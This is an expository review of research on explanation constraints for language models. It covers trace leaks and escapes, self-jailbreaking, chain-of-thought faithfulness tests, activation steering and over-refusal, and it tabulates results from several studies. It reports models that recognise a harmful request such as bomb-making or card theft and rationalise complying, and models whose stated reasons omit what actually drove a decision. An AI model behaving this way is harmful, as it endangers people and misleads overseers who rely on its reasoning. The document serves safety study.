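# Can Constraints on a Model's Explanations Reduce Harmful Reasoning?

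## What is a constraint on a model's explanation, and what harm is it meant to reduce?

Language models can give reasons along with their answers. A *rationale* is any text or marking presented as the reason for a model's output, such as highlighted words in a document, a short justification after a verdict, or pages of working before it. An *explanation constraint* is a rule, check, revision or penalty that developers apply to a rationale once the model has produced it. Examples include a filter that deletes abusive sentences and a training penalty on reasons that appeal to an applicant's religion. Developers use these constraints because a rationale can contain harmful content or lead the model to a harmful answer. A constraint may change what the model does or only how its reasons read, and people who look only at the reasons can easily confuse the two.

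In an invented case, a letting agency screens tenants with an assistant that runs on a language model. One applicant earns more than three times the rent, and her last landlord recommends her. The assistant writes that her income and references are in order, but that she comes from Eastfield, that tenants from Eastfield tend to fall behind, and that the agency should reject her. Her neighbourhood doesn't show how she pays her rent, and in many cities neighbourhood closely tracks ethnicity or class.

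### Before or after the decision

What a constraint can do depends a good deal on when the rationale was produced. A *feature attribution* gives each input word or feature a number for its influence on the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ estimates how much the i-th token (a word or piece of one) mattered to the prediction. Some methods delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. A third group, of which LIME is the best known, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input. All of these methods need a prediction to explain, so the attribution normally comes after the decision. For the rejected applicant, it might give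 "Eastfield" a high number and her salary a low one. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) describes exceptions, in which one component first picks out the important words and the predictor then receives only those.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an explanation that comes after the decision it explains. Most feature attributions qualify, and Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, use the term for tools of that sort. With language models the more familiar kind is prose: the model answers, then writes why. Sun sets out the order in two steps:

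y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

The model generates an answer y from the input x, then generates an explanation z from both x and y. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) points out that the term *post-hoc* fits because the explanation is conditioned on a label the model has already chosen, so z does not affect y.

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Here the order turns round:

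r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

The trace r is now part of the model's input when it produces y. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering, but ordinary models can do it on request. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, got both kinds of prose from the same models by asking for the answer first in one setting and the steps first in the other. A reasoning model may supply both in one output, with a trace before the answer and a tidier explanation within the answer, and the two can disagree. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) gives the example of a model that guesses in its trace and then presents the guess as the result of careful derivation.

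The formula for the trace shows that the answer can depend on r, but not that it does, or that it depends on r in the way the words suggest. *Faithfulness* is how accurately a rationale reflects what actually produced the output. Sun separates it from plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing the rationale seems to a human reader, and researchers have found models whose plausible reasons had little to do with their answers. Some unfaithfulness may be unavoidable in a post-hoc explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation that completely matched the original model would make the model superfluous. They reply that people rely on expert judgement all the time, although experts' explanations often fail to match the process that led to the judgement. That seems a fair defence of reading explanations, but it is much less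 help to someone who wants to change a decision by editing its explanation, because the edit can work only through whatever connection the text has to the decision.

### Harm in the text and harm in the decision

*Harmful reasoning* is a rationale that contains dangerous or abusive content, or that leads the model to a harmful answer or action. These two problems often need different remedies.

A model's reasoning trace can contain harmful content even when the model refuses the request. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, describe a case in which a user asks how to cook poison into someone's food. In the trace, the model considers kinds of toxin, dosage and ways to mask the taste, and then it declines to answer and suggests a crisis line. *TRACE* (2026) has a similar example about cheating a drug test. The refusal doesn't prevent exposure of this material if a user can read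 the trace, a log stores it, or another program receives it.

The other problem is that a trace may lead the model towards a harmful act even if it contains nothing that would help a poisoner. *HarmThoughts* (2026) calls the gradual version harm propagation: the model suppresses an initial refusal, finds a justification for complying, and breaks the task into steps it can carry out. In a *self-jailbreak*, a model recognises a request as harmful and then reasons its way to complying. ("Jailbreak" ordinarily means a user's trick for getting past a model's safety training.) In an example from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model identifies a question about building a bomb as dangerous, supposes that the user could be a student, and answers. The model may also assume that attaching a warning makes the answer acceptable, or become confused by the prompt's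 contradictory logic. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) defines the behaviour in nearly the same way. Both definitions require the model to recognise the danger; Mao and colleagues call the failure to notice it harm misidentification.

The reasoning trace and the answer can differ, so evaluators need to judge them separately. Li and colleagues score each from 1 to 5 under twenty safety principles and count it as harmful if any of its scores is 4 or higher. A *leak* is a harmful trace followed by a safe answer, and an *escape* is a harmless-looking trace followed by a harmful answer. These labels depend on the threshold. For example, a trace whose highest score is 3.5 counts as harmless, so a harmful answer after it counts as an escape.

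Harmful reasoning is different from bad logic, but the term "reasoning safety" is used for the absence of either. Li and colleagues use it to mean that the trace contains no harmful content. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) uses it to mean that the reasoning is sound and economical, so its list of unsafe behaviours includes calculation errors and premature conclusions, and it places a logically sound chain with harmful content outside its scope. The case against the applicant from Eastfield can easily be put in valid form, with its fault in the first premise: the agency should reject anyone from an area with many late payers, Eastfield is such an area, and she comes from Eastfield, so the agency should reject her.

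### Where a constraint can act

Developers can place a constraint at four points, and the points differ in which answers they can reach.

| Point of action | Can it alter the present answer? | Can it alter later answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Display: what the user sees | No | No |
| Release: a condition for letting the answer out | It can block the answer or put a refusal in its place | No |
| Revision: a new draft of the reasons, then a new answer | Yes | Only if the revised text stays in the conversation |
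| Training: the model's weights | No | Yes |

Some constraints limit which parts of a model's reasoning are displayed to users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers, who can access the raw traces of the gpt-oss models, not to show them to users because they may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's own instructions. It recommends showing a summary from a second model that reviews the trace and blocks harmful material. This can prevent most of the harm from a leak, since that harm comes from the text reaching the user.

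Hiding a model's reasoning from the reader does not change the answer. When safety systems flagged part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the company encrypted the passage so that the user could not read it but the model could still use it in composing its response. Claude 4 models do not produce these encrypted blocks, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, but what the reader sees can still differ from what the model uses. Anthropic now lets developers show a summary of the reasoning or omit it, and the block passes back to the model in later turns the same way in either case. The current edition of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* adds that Claude Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 and higher keep the thinking from earlier turns in context. A trace that no user has seen may therefore affect the next answer. To prevent that, a developer would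 have to remove the trace from the model's input, not just hide it from the user.

Suppose the letting agency installs a display filter that deletes the sentence about Eastfield. The applicant's rejection letter now mentions her income and her references. She is still rejected, and she has lost the one piece of evidence that might have supported a complaint. By the definitions above, the filter has turned a case with harmful reasons and a harmful decision into an escape. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "fairwashing" for the general danger of covering an unfair model with a fairer explanation.

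**Release.** A release check examines the draft to decide whether the answer may go out. The checker is often a *guard model*, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, divides guard models into plain classifiers and models that reason before labeling the text. Both kinds can moderate another model's inputs and outputs without retraining it or changing how it runs. The checker needs both the trace and the answer, because it will miss every leak if it is given only answers and every escape if it is given only traces.

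At the agency, the check might hold back any rejection whose reasons cite a neighbourhood. The applicant then receives neither a rejection nor an acceptance. Her file may go to a clerk, who may share the assistant's view of Eastfield, and the flat may go to someone else while she waits. The model is unchanged, so the next file from Eastfield will run into the same check.

In **revision**, the system replaces the model's trace r with a corrected trace r′ and then has the model generate a new answer, y′ ~ p(y | x, r′). The new answer is necessary because correcting r while keeping the old y would change only the explanation shown.

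Now the agency deletes the remark about Eastfield and asks for a new decision. The assistant continues from a text that records a good income, a good reference and no objection, so it may well accept the applicant. It may also reject her again, because her address is still on the application form, which is part of x, and the model could cite "weak ties to the area" instead. The effect of the edit depends on how much the decision relied on the deleted sentence. If the rationale is a post-hoc explanation, the agency must also include the criticised explanation in a new request, because the original decision didn't use it. In either case the weights stay the same, so the edit doesn't change how the assistant treats the next applicant in a new conversation.

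Constraints can also be applied during training, which adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. One method is to correct a reasoning trace and train the model on the result. Mao and colleagues divide a trace into three parts, in which the model notices a risk, analyses it, and decides how to respond. In one variant, they keep the first part, rewrite the other two, have the model write a new response, and train on the whole. In another, they leave the faulty reasoning in place and add a self-check, but calculate the training loss only on the self-check and the response, so that the model learns the correction without learning to imitate the fault. Other methods score outputs during training and reward the safer ones. Others penalise a classifier when its feature attributions differ from the words that human annotators marked as relevant, which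 Ghasemi Madani and Minervini call explanation regularization.

The applicant's rejection stands after training unless someone runs her file through the new model. Later applicants from Eastfield may get a decision based on their income and references. But the assistant may instead learn to leave Eastfield out of its stated reasons and keep rejecting people who live there. A penalty based only on the rationale would be the same in both cases.

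### What a constraint can cost

Constraints can reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. When safety training causes this loss, it is called the *safety tax*. Mao and colleagues describe a safety-reasoning trade-off and attribute it to constraints that apply to the entire trace and so disturb steps unrelated to the harm. *SAVeR²* (2026) expresses the tax mathematically. Let L be the model's loss on reasoning tasks (roughly, its error) and Δθ the change that one training step makes to the weights. To first order, the step changes the loss by the inner product ⟨∇L, Δθ⟩, and a positive value is a tax. The method adjusts each safety update so that this product cannot be positive. The guarantee covers individual small steps but not their combined effect.

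A constraint can also reduce accuracy when no training is involved. If the agency's filter deletes every mention of an address before the assistant decides again, it will also delete the observation that the address on a reference letter does not exist.

*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a landlord asks the assistant which of two flats is nearer to Eastfield station, and it declines to discuss the area. A count of harmful answers doesn't include these failures, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) therefore judges each defence by both how often harmful prompts succeed and how often the model refuses harmless ones.

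## How often is a model's reasoning harmful when its answer looks safe?

Leaks were uncommon in the fifteen reasoning models that Li and colleagues examined, and two small models produced more than half of them. When an answer is harmful, a self-jailbreak is often involved. Hiding or filtering the trace doesn't obviously help in those cases, because the user still receives the harmful answer.

### Leaks and escapes in fifteen models

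Li and colleagues gave every model about 41,000 prompts from seven public collections of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored each trace and each answer on twenty principles, such as privacy, child safety and legal compliance. On the physical-harm scale, a detailed description of a harmful act scores 3 and step-by-step instructions score 4. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores for each principle, so a trace reaches the threshold of 4 only with scores such as two 4s, or a 3 and a 5, on the same principle.

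Their broadest measure is H, the mean of the twenty scores. The gap between the stages is

ΔH = H(trace) − H(answer)

This gap was positive for all fifteen models, so traces scored worse than answers on average in every model. But the gaps were very small. The largest, for Gemini Pro 3.1, was 0.0278 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to the average trace scoring 0.56 of a point worse than its answer on one of the twenty principles and the same on the other nineteen. Because most prompts scored close to 1 at both stages, the average can hide a few serious cases, so the rates of leaks and escapes are more informative.

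| Model | Mean gap, ΔH | Leaks (% of prompts) | Escapes (% of prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 0.0208 | 3.05 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0049 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0087 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 0.0068 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.0083 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.0278 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think | 0.0082 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
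| Qwen3-8B-Think | 0.0105 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0117 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.0017 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0122 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0093 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0083 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.0178 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0219 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

DeepMath-Zero-7B leaked on about 1,250 prompts, Gemini Pro 3.1 on about 200 and GPT-OSS-20B on about eight. But GPT-OSS-20B had the second-largest mean gap. Its traces were slightly worse than its answers on average, but almost never seriously harmful when the answer was safe. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the second-smallest gap but the second-highest leak rate.

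These percentages are shares of all prompts, so the share among safe answers must be a little higher. We can calculate an upper limit for it from the published averages. No score can fall below 1, so if a fraction p of a model's answers reached 4, the average of its highest scores is at least 1 + 3p. That average was 1.3068 for DeepMath-Zero-7B's answers, so p is at most 10.2%, and at most 3.4% of its safe answers followed a harmful trace. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 0.5% for Gemini Pro 3.1 and less than 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

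Escapes outnumbered leaks in six of the fifteen models, including both Claude models and Kimi-K2.5. Prompts where both the trace and the answer were harmful add equally to the two totals, so these six models must have produced more harmful answers than harmful traces. Li and colleagues conclude that traces consistently expose risk beyond the answers. The mean scores support this, and every model had some leaks that a check of answers alone would miss, but it does not follow that serious harm is usually in the trace. In one escape, a user asked for "recipes" that might exist in a video game. The model's trace sorted the game's items into categories, but its answer contained assembly steps for real weapons.

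Harm also clustered by subject. Misinformation scored worst over both stages, while legal compliance showed the clearest difference between trace and answer.

### How far to trust the scores

Li and colleagues compared the judges with three people on 80 samples, balanced across the failure classes. Each sample had twenty scores, giving 1,600 comparisons, though these were not independent. They measured agreement on whether a score reached 4 with Cohen's kappa, which accounts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Between judges and people, kappa was 0.708 for traces and 0.741 for answers. Among the people themselves, it was 0.623 and 0.683. The judges therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

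A balanced sample can't show how often the judges raise false alarms on ordinary traces, and because leaks are rare, even a small error rate could greatly inflate the count. If the judges wrongly flagged one harmless trace in 200, they would report about 200 false leaks over 41,000 prompts, as many as Gemini Pro 3.1's total. Eighty samples are far too few to rule this out. Requiring high scores from both judges makes such errors less likely, unless the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, also graded their own output, since both are among the fifteen models.

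One published example suggests that a leak can be mild. A user asked how to injure a child and make it look like an accident. In the quoted part of its trace, the small DeepSeek model noted that this was illegal and raised the idea of using props to simulate the scene. Its answer made the same suggestion but counted as safe. The quotation doesn't show why the trace crossed the threshold for harm and the answer did not.

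Li and colleagues class five of the fifteen models as closed but do not say whether those models' traces were raw text or summaries. A provider's summary may leave out harmful passages, as OpenAI recommends for summaries of gpt-oss traces, so a low leak rate could reflect the summary more than the model's reasoning. The researchers limit their claims to visible reasoning, so the figures may still describe what a user would have seen. But comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5's leak rate of 0.08% with DeepMath-Zero-7B's 3.05% may mean comparing summaries with raw traces.

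### A remedy that does not touch the text

Li and colleagues also tested a way of reducing the harm. It is not an explanation constraint, because it changes the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. For each principle k, they averaged the activations that accompanied unsafe outputs and those that accompanied safe ones. The direction from the unsafe average to the safe average, scaled to length 1, is vₖ. If the activation h for a new prompt lies closer to the unsafe average for some principles, the method adds their directions:

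h′ = h + α Σ vₖ

Here α sets the strength, and the sum covers only the principles that passed the test. The change happens once, after the model has read the prompt and before it writes anything, so it can affect both the trace and the answer.

The largest reduction in harmful reasoning was 77.2%. On about 2,000 held-out prompts, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's harmful traces fell from 237 to 54 after the intervention, but its harmful answers fell only from 212 to 161. At least 107 of the remaining harmful answers, or about two-thirds, therefore followed a trace below the threshold. Someone who monitored only the traces would have seen a large improvement and missed those answers.

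The larger DeepSeek distilled model improved more evenly on the same prompts, with harmful traces falling by 44.4% and harmful answers by 43.6%. It kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general benchmarks, going from 74.4% to 72.7%. MiMo's accuracy fell further, from 63.0% to 54.4%, so the model with the best safety figure did not have the best accuracy figure. Li and colleagues do not report over-refusal rates for either model.

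These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. First, when the researchers repeated the intervention over several tokens, the larger DeepSeek model's safety scores improved further, but its text became repetitive or went off topic. They note that a judge may rate such text as safe simply because it contains nothing usable. Second, the starting counts are hard to reconcile with the main study. The smaller DeepSeek model gave 587 harmful answers to the 2,000 or so prompts, about 29%, whereas its average scores on the 41,000 prompts imply a rate of at most 25%. Different generation settings might explain the gap.

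### Recognising the danger and answering anyway

A self-jailbreak ends in a harmful answer, so it isn't counted as a leak. Mao and colleagues looked for self-jailbreaks among the harmful answers that reasoning models gave to 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests, many of them disguised. A guard model judged which answers were harmful. The researchers split each trace into its three stages (noticing a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond), and a second language model checked whether the first stage explicitly recognised a risk. Self-jailbreaks made up nearly 80% of the harmful answers from Qwen3-32B and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In the remaining cases, the models did not recognise the harm at all.

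Both figures are shares of harmful answers, not of prompts. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41.5% of 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. If that rate also held in the main analysis, the model reasoned its way into a harmful answer on roughly a third of the prompts.

Mao and colleagues also counted how often the models used each justification for complying. Adding a warning and answering anyway made up more than half of the self-jailbreaks in every model, and faulty logic was rare.

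| Model | Warning added (%) | Intent recast as benign (%) | Faulty logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.97 | 40.91 | 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58.53 | 39.17 | 2.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.91 | 36.94 | 5.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.20 | 38.60 | 3.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.96 | 36.86 | 4.18 |

The proportions hardly vary from model to model, perhaps partly because of the classification rule. The judge must treat refusal as the only correct response and count any substantive answer as a failure, whatever warnings come with it. That standard is right for a request to build a bomb, but a model would also fail for giving a careful partial answer to a request that deserved one, probably under "warning added". Two human experts agreed fairly closely with the automatic labels, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. Most disagreements were about whether to label a case as faulty logic or benign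 intent.

If the labels are right, teaching a model to detect danger would prevent few of these failures, because the model has usually detected it already. Mao and colleagues therefore aim their training method, Chain-of-Guardrail, at the later stages of the trace.

It is harder to say how much of the harm the reasoning causes. Mao and colleagues also ran three Qwen3 models on the 2,000 prompts with reasoning switched off. The rate of harmful answers fell for all three, from 41.4% to 35.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 35.6% to 32.3% for the 14-billion one, and from 41.5% to 30.9% for the 32-billion one. Yet Qwen3-32B still gave about three-quarters as many harmful answers without reasoning as with it. A self-jailbreak could therefore accompany 80% of a model's harmful answers even if the model would have given many of them anyway, with the trace containing a justification for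 an answer that was already likely.

### Losing refusals after harmless training

*Self-Jailbreaking* tested nine models that had learned to reason from mathematics, code or science problems. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, their rates ranged from 60% to 95%. Harmful training material did not cause the increase.

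When the researchers asked three of the models to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe, so they could still recognise harm. But they did not always refuse. In a typical trace, the user asked for a plan to steal card details from a shop's customers. The model called this a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although nothing in the request indicated this, and supplied the plan. The researchers found no phrases like "maybe the user" in that model family's reasoning data, so the model had not simply copied the excuse.

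The two papers use the same name for the behaviour but define it differently. *Self-Jailbreaking* excludes cases in which the user attempts any deception, whereas WildJailbreak contains many deceptive prompts. Mao and colleagues' faulty-logic type depends on a contradiction in the prompt, so it fits the narrower definition poorly. *Self-Jailbreaking* also requires at least one sentence in which the model rationalises complying. The most common type in Mao and colleagues' count might not qualify, because the model notes the danger, adds a warning and answers without inventing an excuse.

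This probably helps explain why the rates differ so much. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, the behaviour accompanied 20% to 60% of harmful answers, depending on the model, compared with 80% to 94% for the two models above. The models, prompts and thresholds for harm also differ. *Self-Jailbreaking* counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 2 out of 5, and a mostly unhelpful answer gets a 2 if it contains one non-trivial detail. GPT-5 did the labelling, and on 250 traces that the researchers had annotated by hand, it found 93.0% of those with a self-jailbreak, and 93.9% of its positive labels were correct.

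The paper goes further than Mao and colleagues in testing whether the sentences themselves matter. The researchers derived two measures from the model's activations, one of its tendency to comply and one of perceived harmfulness. In 102 cases, they stopped a trace at a rationalising sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the preceding text unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed both by 0.2 or less. This is good evidence that a single written sentence can shift the model's internal state. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because the comparison recorded only activations, not changes in the final answer. The researchers did restore refusals after a self-jailbreak, but they did so by directly raising perceived harmfulness in the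 activations.

To reduce harmful answers, the researchers added just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples used to train s1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each safety example, a model recalls a usage policy and explains why a request breaks it. Training on the mixture from the start cut s1.1's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the same method cut a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. Accuracy in mathematics and science did not suffer. The new s1.1 model was less compliant by the activation measure, which raises the concern that it may refuse harmless requests too often, but the researchers did not report a rate for such refusals.

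Around 37% of the retrained s1.1 model's safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking in the trace. That is more than ten times the highest leak rate in Li and colleagues' study, because a leak must contain dangerous content, while a self-jailbreaking sentence may only suggest an excuse. In the paper's example of self-jailbreaking, a user asks for a computer virus. The model considers explaining what such a virus is or discussing its history, then decides that even a curious user should not get instructions, and refuses. Filtering out every such passage would remove self-jailbreaking from many traces without making the answers any safer.

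## Does changing the written explanation change the decision?

Changing a written explanation can change a decision only if the model uses the explanation when it decides. How much models do this varies widely and depends as much on the task as on the model. In one set of small chat models, deleting the reasoning trace usually did not change the answer, but replacing it with an argument for the opposite answer changed 10% to 78% of answers. Reasoning models seem to depend more on their traces, though the explanations they give afterwards often omit what changed the answer.

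### Decision first, trace first, or a mixture

Rewriting a post-hoc explanation leaves the decision as it was, because the model had already made it.

When the trace comes first, the matter is less simple. *Project Ariadne* (2026) writes the answer as

a = f(q, T(q); θ)

where q is the question, T(q) is the trace the model wrote for it, and θ stands for the weights. The question appears twice because it can affect the answer directly as well as through the trace. If f ignores T, editing the trace achieves no more than editing a post-hoc explanation, even though the trace came first. If f depends on T alone, whoever controls the trace controls the answer. Most systems lie somewhere between, so an edited trace competes with whatever the model takes straight from the question.

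A trace and an answer can also agree because they share a cause. Suppose the letting agency's assistant has learned to associate Eastfield with late rent. That association could produce both the remark about the area and the rejection. Deleting the remark would then leave the cause of the rejection in place. To test whether the trace itself affects the answer, an experimenter has to replace a step by hand and see whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* writes this intervention as do(sₖ = sₖ′), where sₖ′ contradicts the original step sₖ. It then lets the model rewrite the later steps, so the model may bring back the reason that was removed.

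*Breaking the Chain* (2026) gives the example of a short program that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model's trace records y = 4 and its answer is 8. The researchers change the 4 to a 7 and require the model to supply only the final value, so it cannot write out a correction first. A model that follows its trace should answer 14, while one that works from the program will still answer 8.

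### The tests of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four tests of this kind and ran them mainly on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. They cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer. They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. They replaced the trace with dots to see whether extra text helps regardless of its content. They also paraphrased the trace to see whether its exact wording carried hidden information.

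Each of the first two tests gives a curve showing how often the answer matched the original, plotted against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake. The area above the curve measures how much the answers depend on the trace. It is 0 if no answers change and rises as more do.

| Task | Dependence, trace cut short | Dependence, mistake added | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
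|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The trace changed more than 60% of the model's answers to the algebra problems and fewer than 10% of its answers to the school science questions. Accuracy gains did not reliably show how much the answers depended on the trace. The trace improved accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet only the AQuA answers depended on it more. The dots gave no improvement, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, so the content of the trace probably mattered more than its length or phrasing. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of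 the tasks.

Another test plants a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checks whether the trace reports the cue's influence when the cue changes the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this method. Chua and Evans (2025) report in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that earlier models such as GPT-3.5 gave reasons that did not mention the cues.

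Cutting or corrupting a trace tests whether it affects the answer, while planting a cue tests whether the trace reports what affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the cue. In examples that fail the cue test, it replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. An explanation constraint needs both properties, because editing a trace can't change an answer that doesn't depend on it, and an editor can't delete Eastfield from a trace that never mentions it.

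Almost any disturbance can occasionally change an answer, so later work has made the first kind of test stricter. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares an edit that should change the answer with a placebo edit that preserves the meaning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) requires the answer to change to a particular target, not just get worse. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), the trace is more plausibly connected to the decision when targeted edits reliably change the answer, but a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

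### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer could be detected inside it before it began writing its reasoning. They used five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from Gemma 2 and three from Qwen 2.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, an action is socially acceptable, or a statement about sport is plausible.

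The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the final colon. From 500 training examples, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and took the difference:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

They then scored 500 new questions by how closely each activation pointed along w. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

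In a separate experiment, they took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced its trace, first with an ellipsis and then with a version that implied the opposite answer. GPT-5 wrote these versions by making small changes, such as negations, without stating the answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Answer readable before the trace (AUC) | Answers changed, trace deleted (%) | Answers changed, opposite trace (%) |
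|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On anachronisms, the models hardly needed their traces, yet a misleading trace often changed their answers. Cox and colleagues conclude that a model can form an answer early and still abandon it when the text argues for a different one. This suggests that developers will usually achieve less by deleting a bad reason than by replacing it with a better one. Social acceptability is the closest of these tasks to judging harm. On that task, the model's answer could be read almost perfectly before it wrote the trace, and was the hardest to change with a trace arguing for the opposite answer.

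If the answer stays the same after the trace is deleted, the trace was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it when it was available and reached the same answer another way without it. The result also depends on how researchers remove the trace. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% on logic with reasoning and 72.4% when told to answer directly, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have changed without a trace. In the ellipsis test, none of the 50 answers changed. The ellipsis prompt still contained worked examples with reasoning, which may have made the task easier.

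Cox and colleagues then tested whether w could change the answer. They added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, much as Li and colleagues did with their safety directions. A positive multiple pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, they steered equally strongly in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than random steering for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the larger models. Random steering also changed answers, levelling off at around half of them, as one would expect from a model that was guessing. The steering continued while the model stated its answer, so some of its effect may have been on the final word rather than on an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open.

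When steering produced a wrong answer, the model's reasons often changed to support it. In one case, the model justified its new answer to a sports question by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The researchers call this confabulation, meaning that the conclusion follows from a false premise. In other cases, the conclusion did not follow even though the premises were true. One model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

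GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 200 of these failures. It labeled 47 as confabulation and 40 as true premises with an unsupported conclusion. The largest group, 108, had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, and this incoherence became more common as the steering grew stronger. It mislabeled the remaining five as sound. When it classified the sample again, 81.5% of its labels stayed the same. So only about a quarter of the sample fits the picture of a model inventing a good argument for a fixed conclusion. The 40 cases with true premises matter more for explanation constraints, because an editor would have found no false premise to correct.

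### How strong beliefs resist better reasons

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, help explain why an edit works on one question and fails on another. In people, confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information so that it supports what they already believe. Wan and colleagues treat the probabilities a model gives to each option when it answers directly as a rough measure of its prior belief, B. They then split the process into two stages:

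P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Here Q is the question, R the trace and A the answer. The belief appears in both factors, so it can affect what the model writes and also how much the writing counts. The researchers measured the strength of the belief by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(1 / log n) Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

A value near 0 means that the model puts almost all its probability on one of the n options, and a value of 1 means that it gives all n the same probability.

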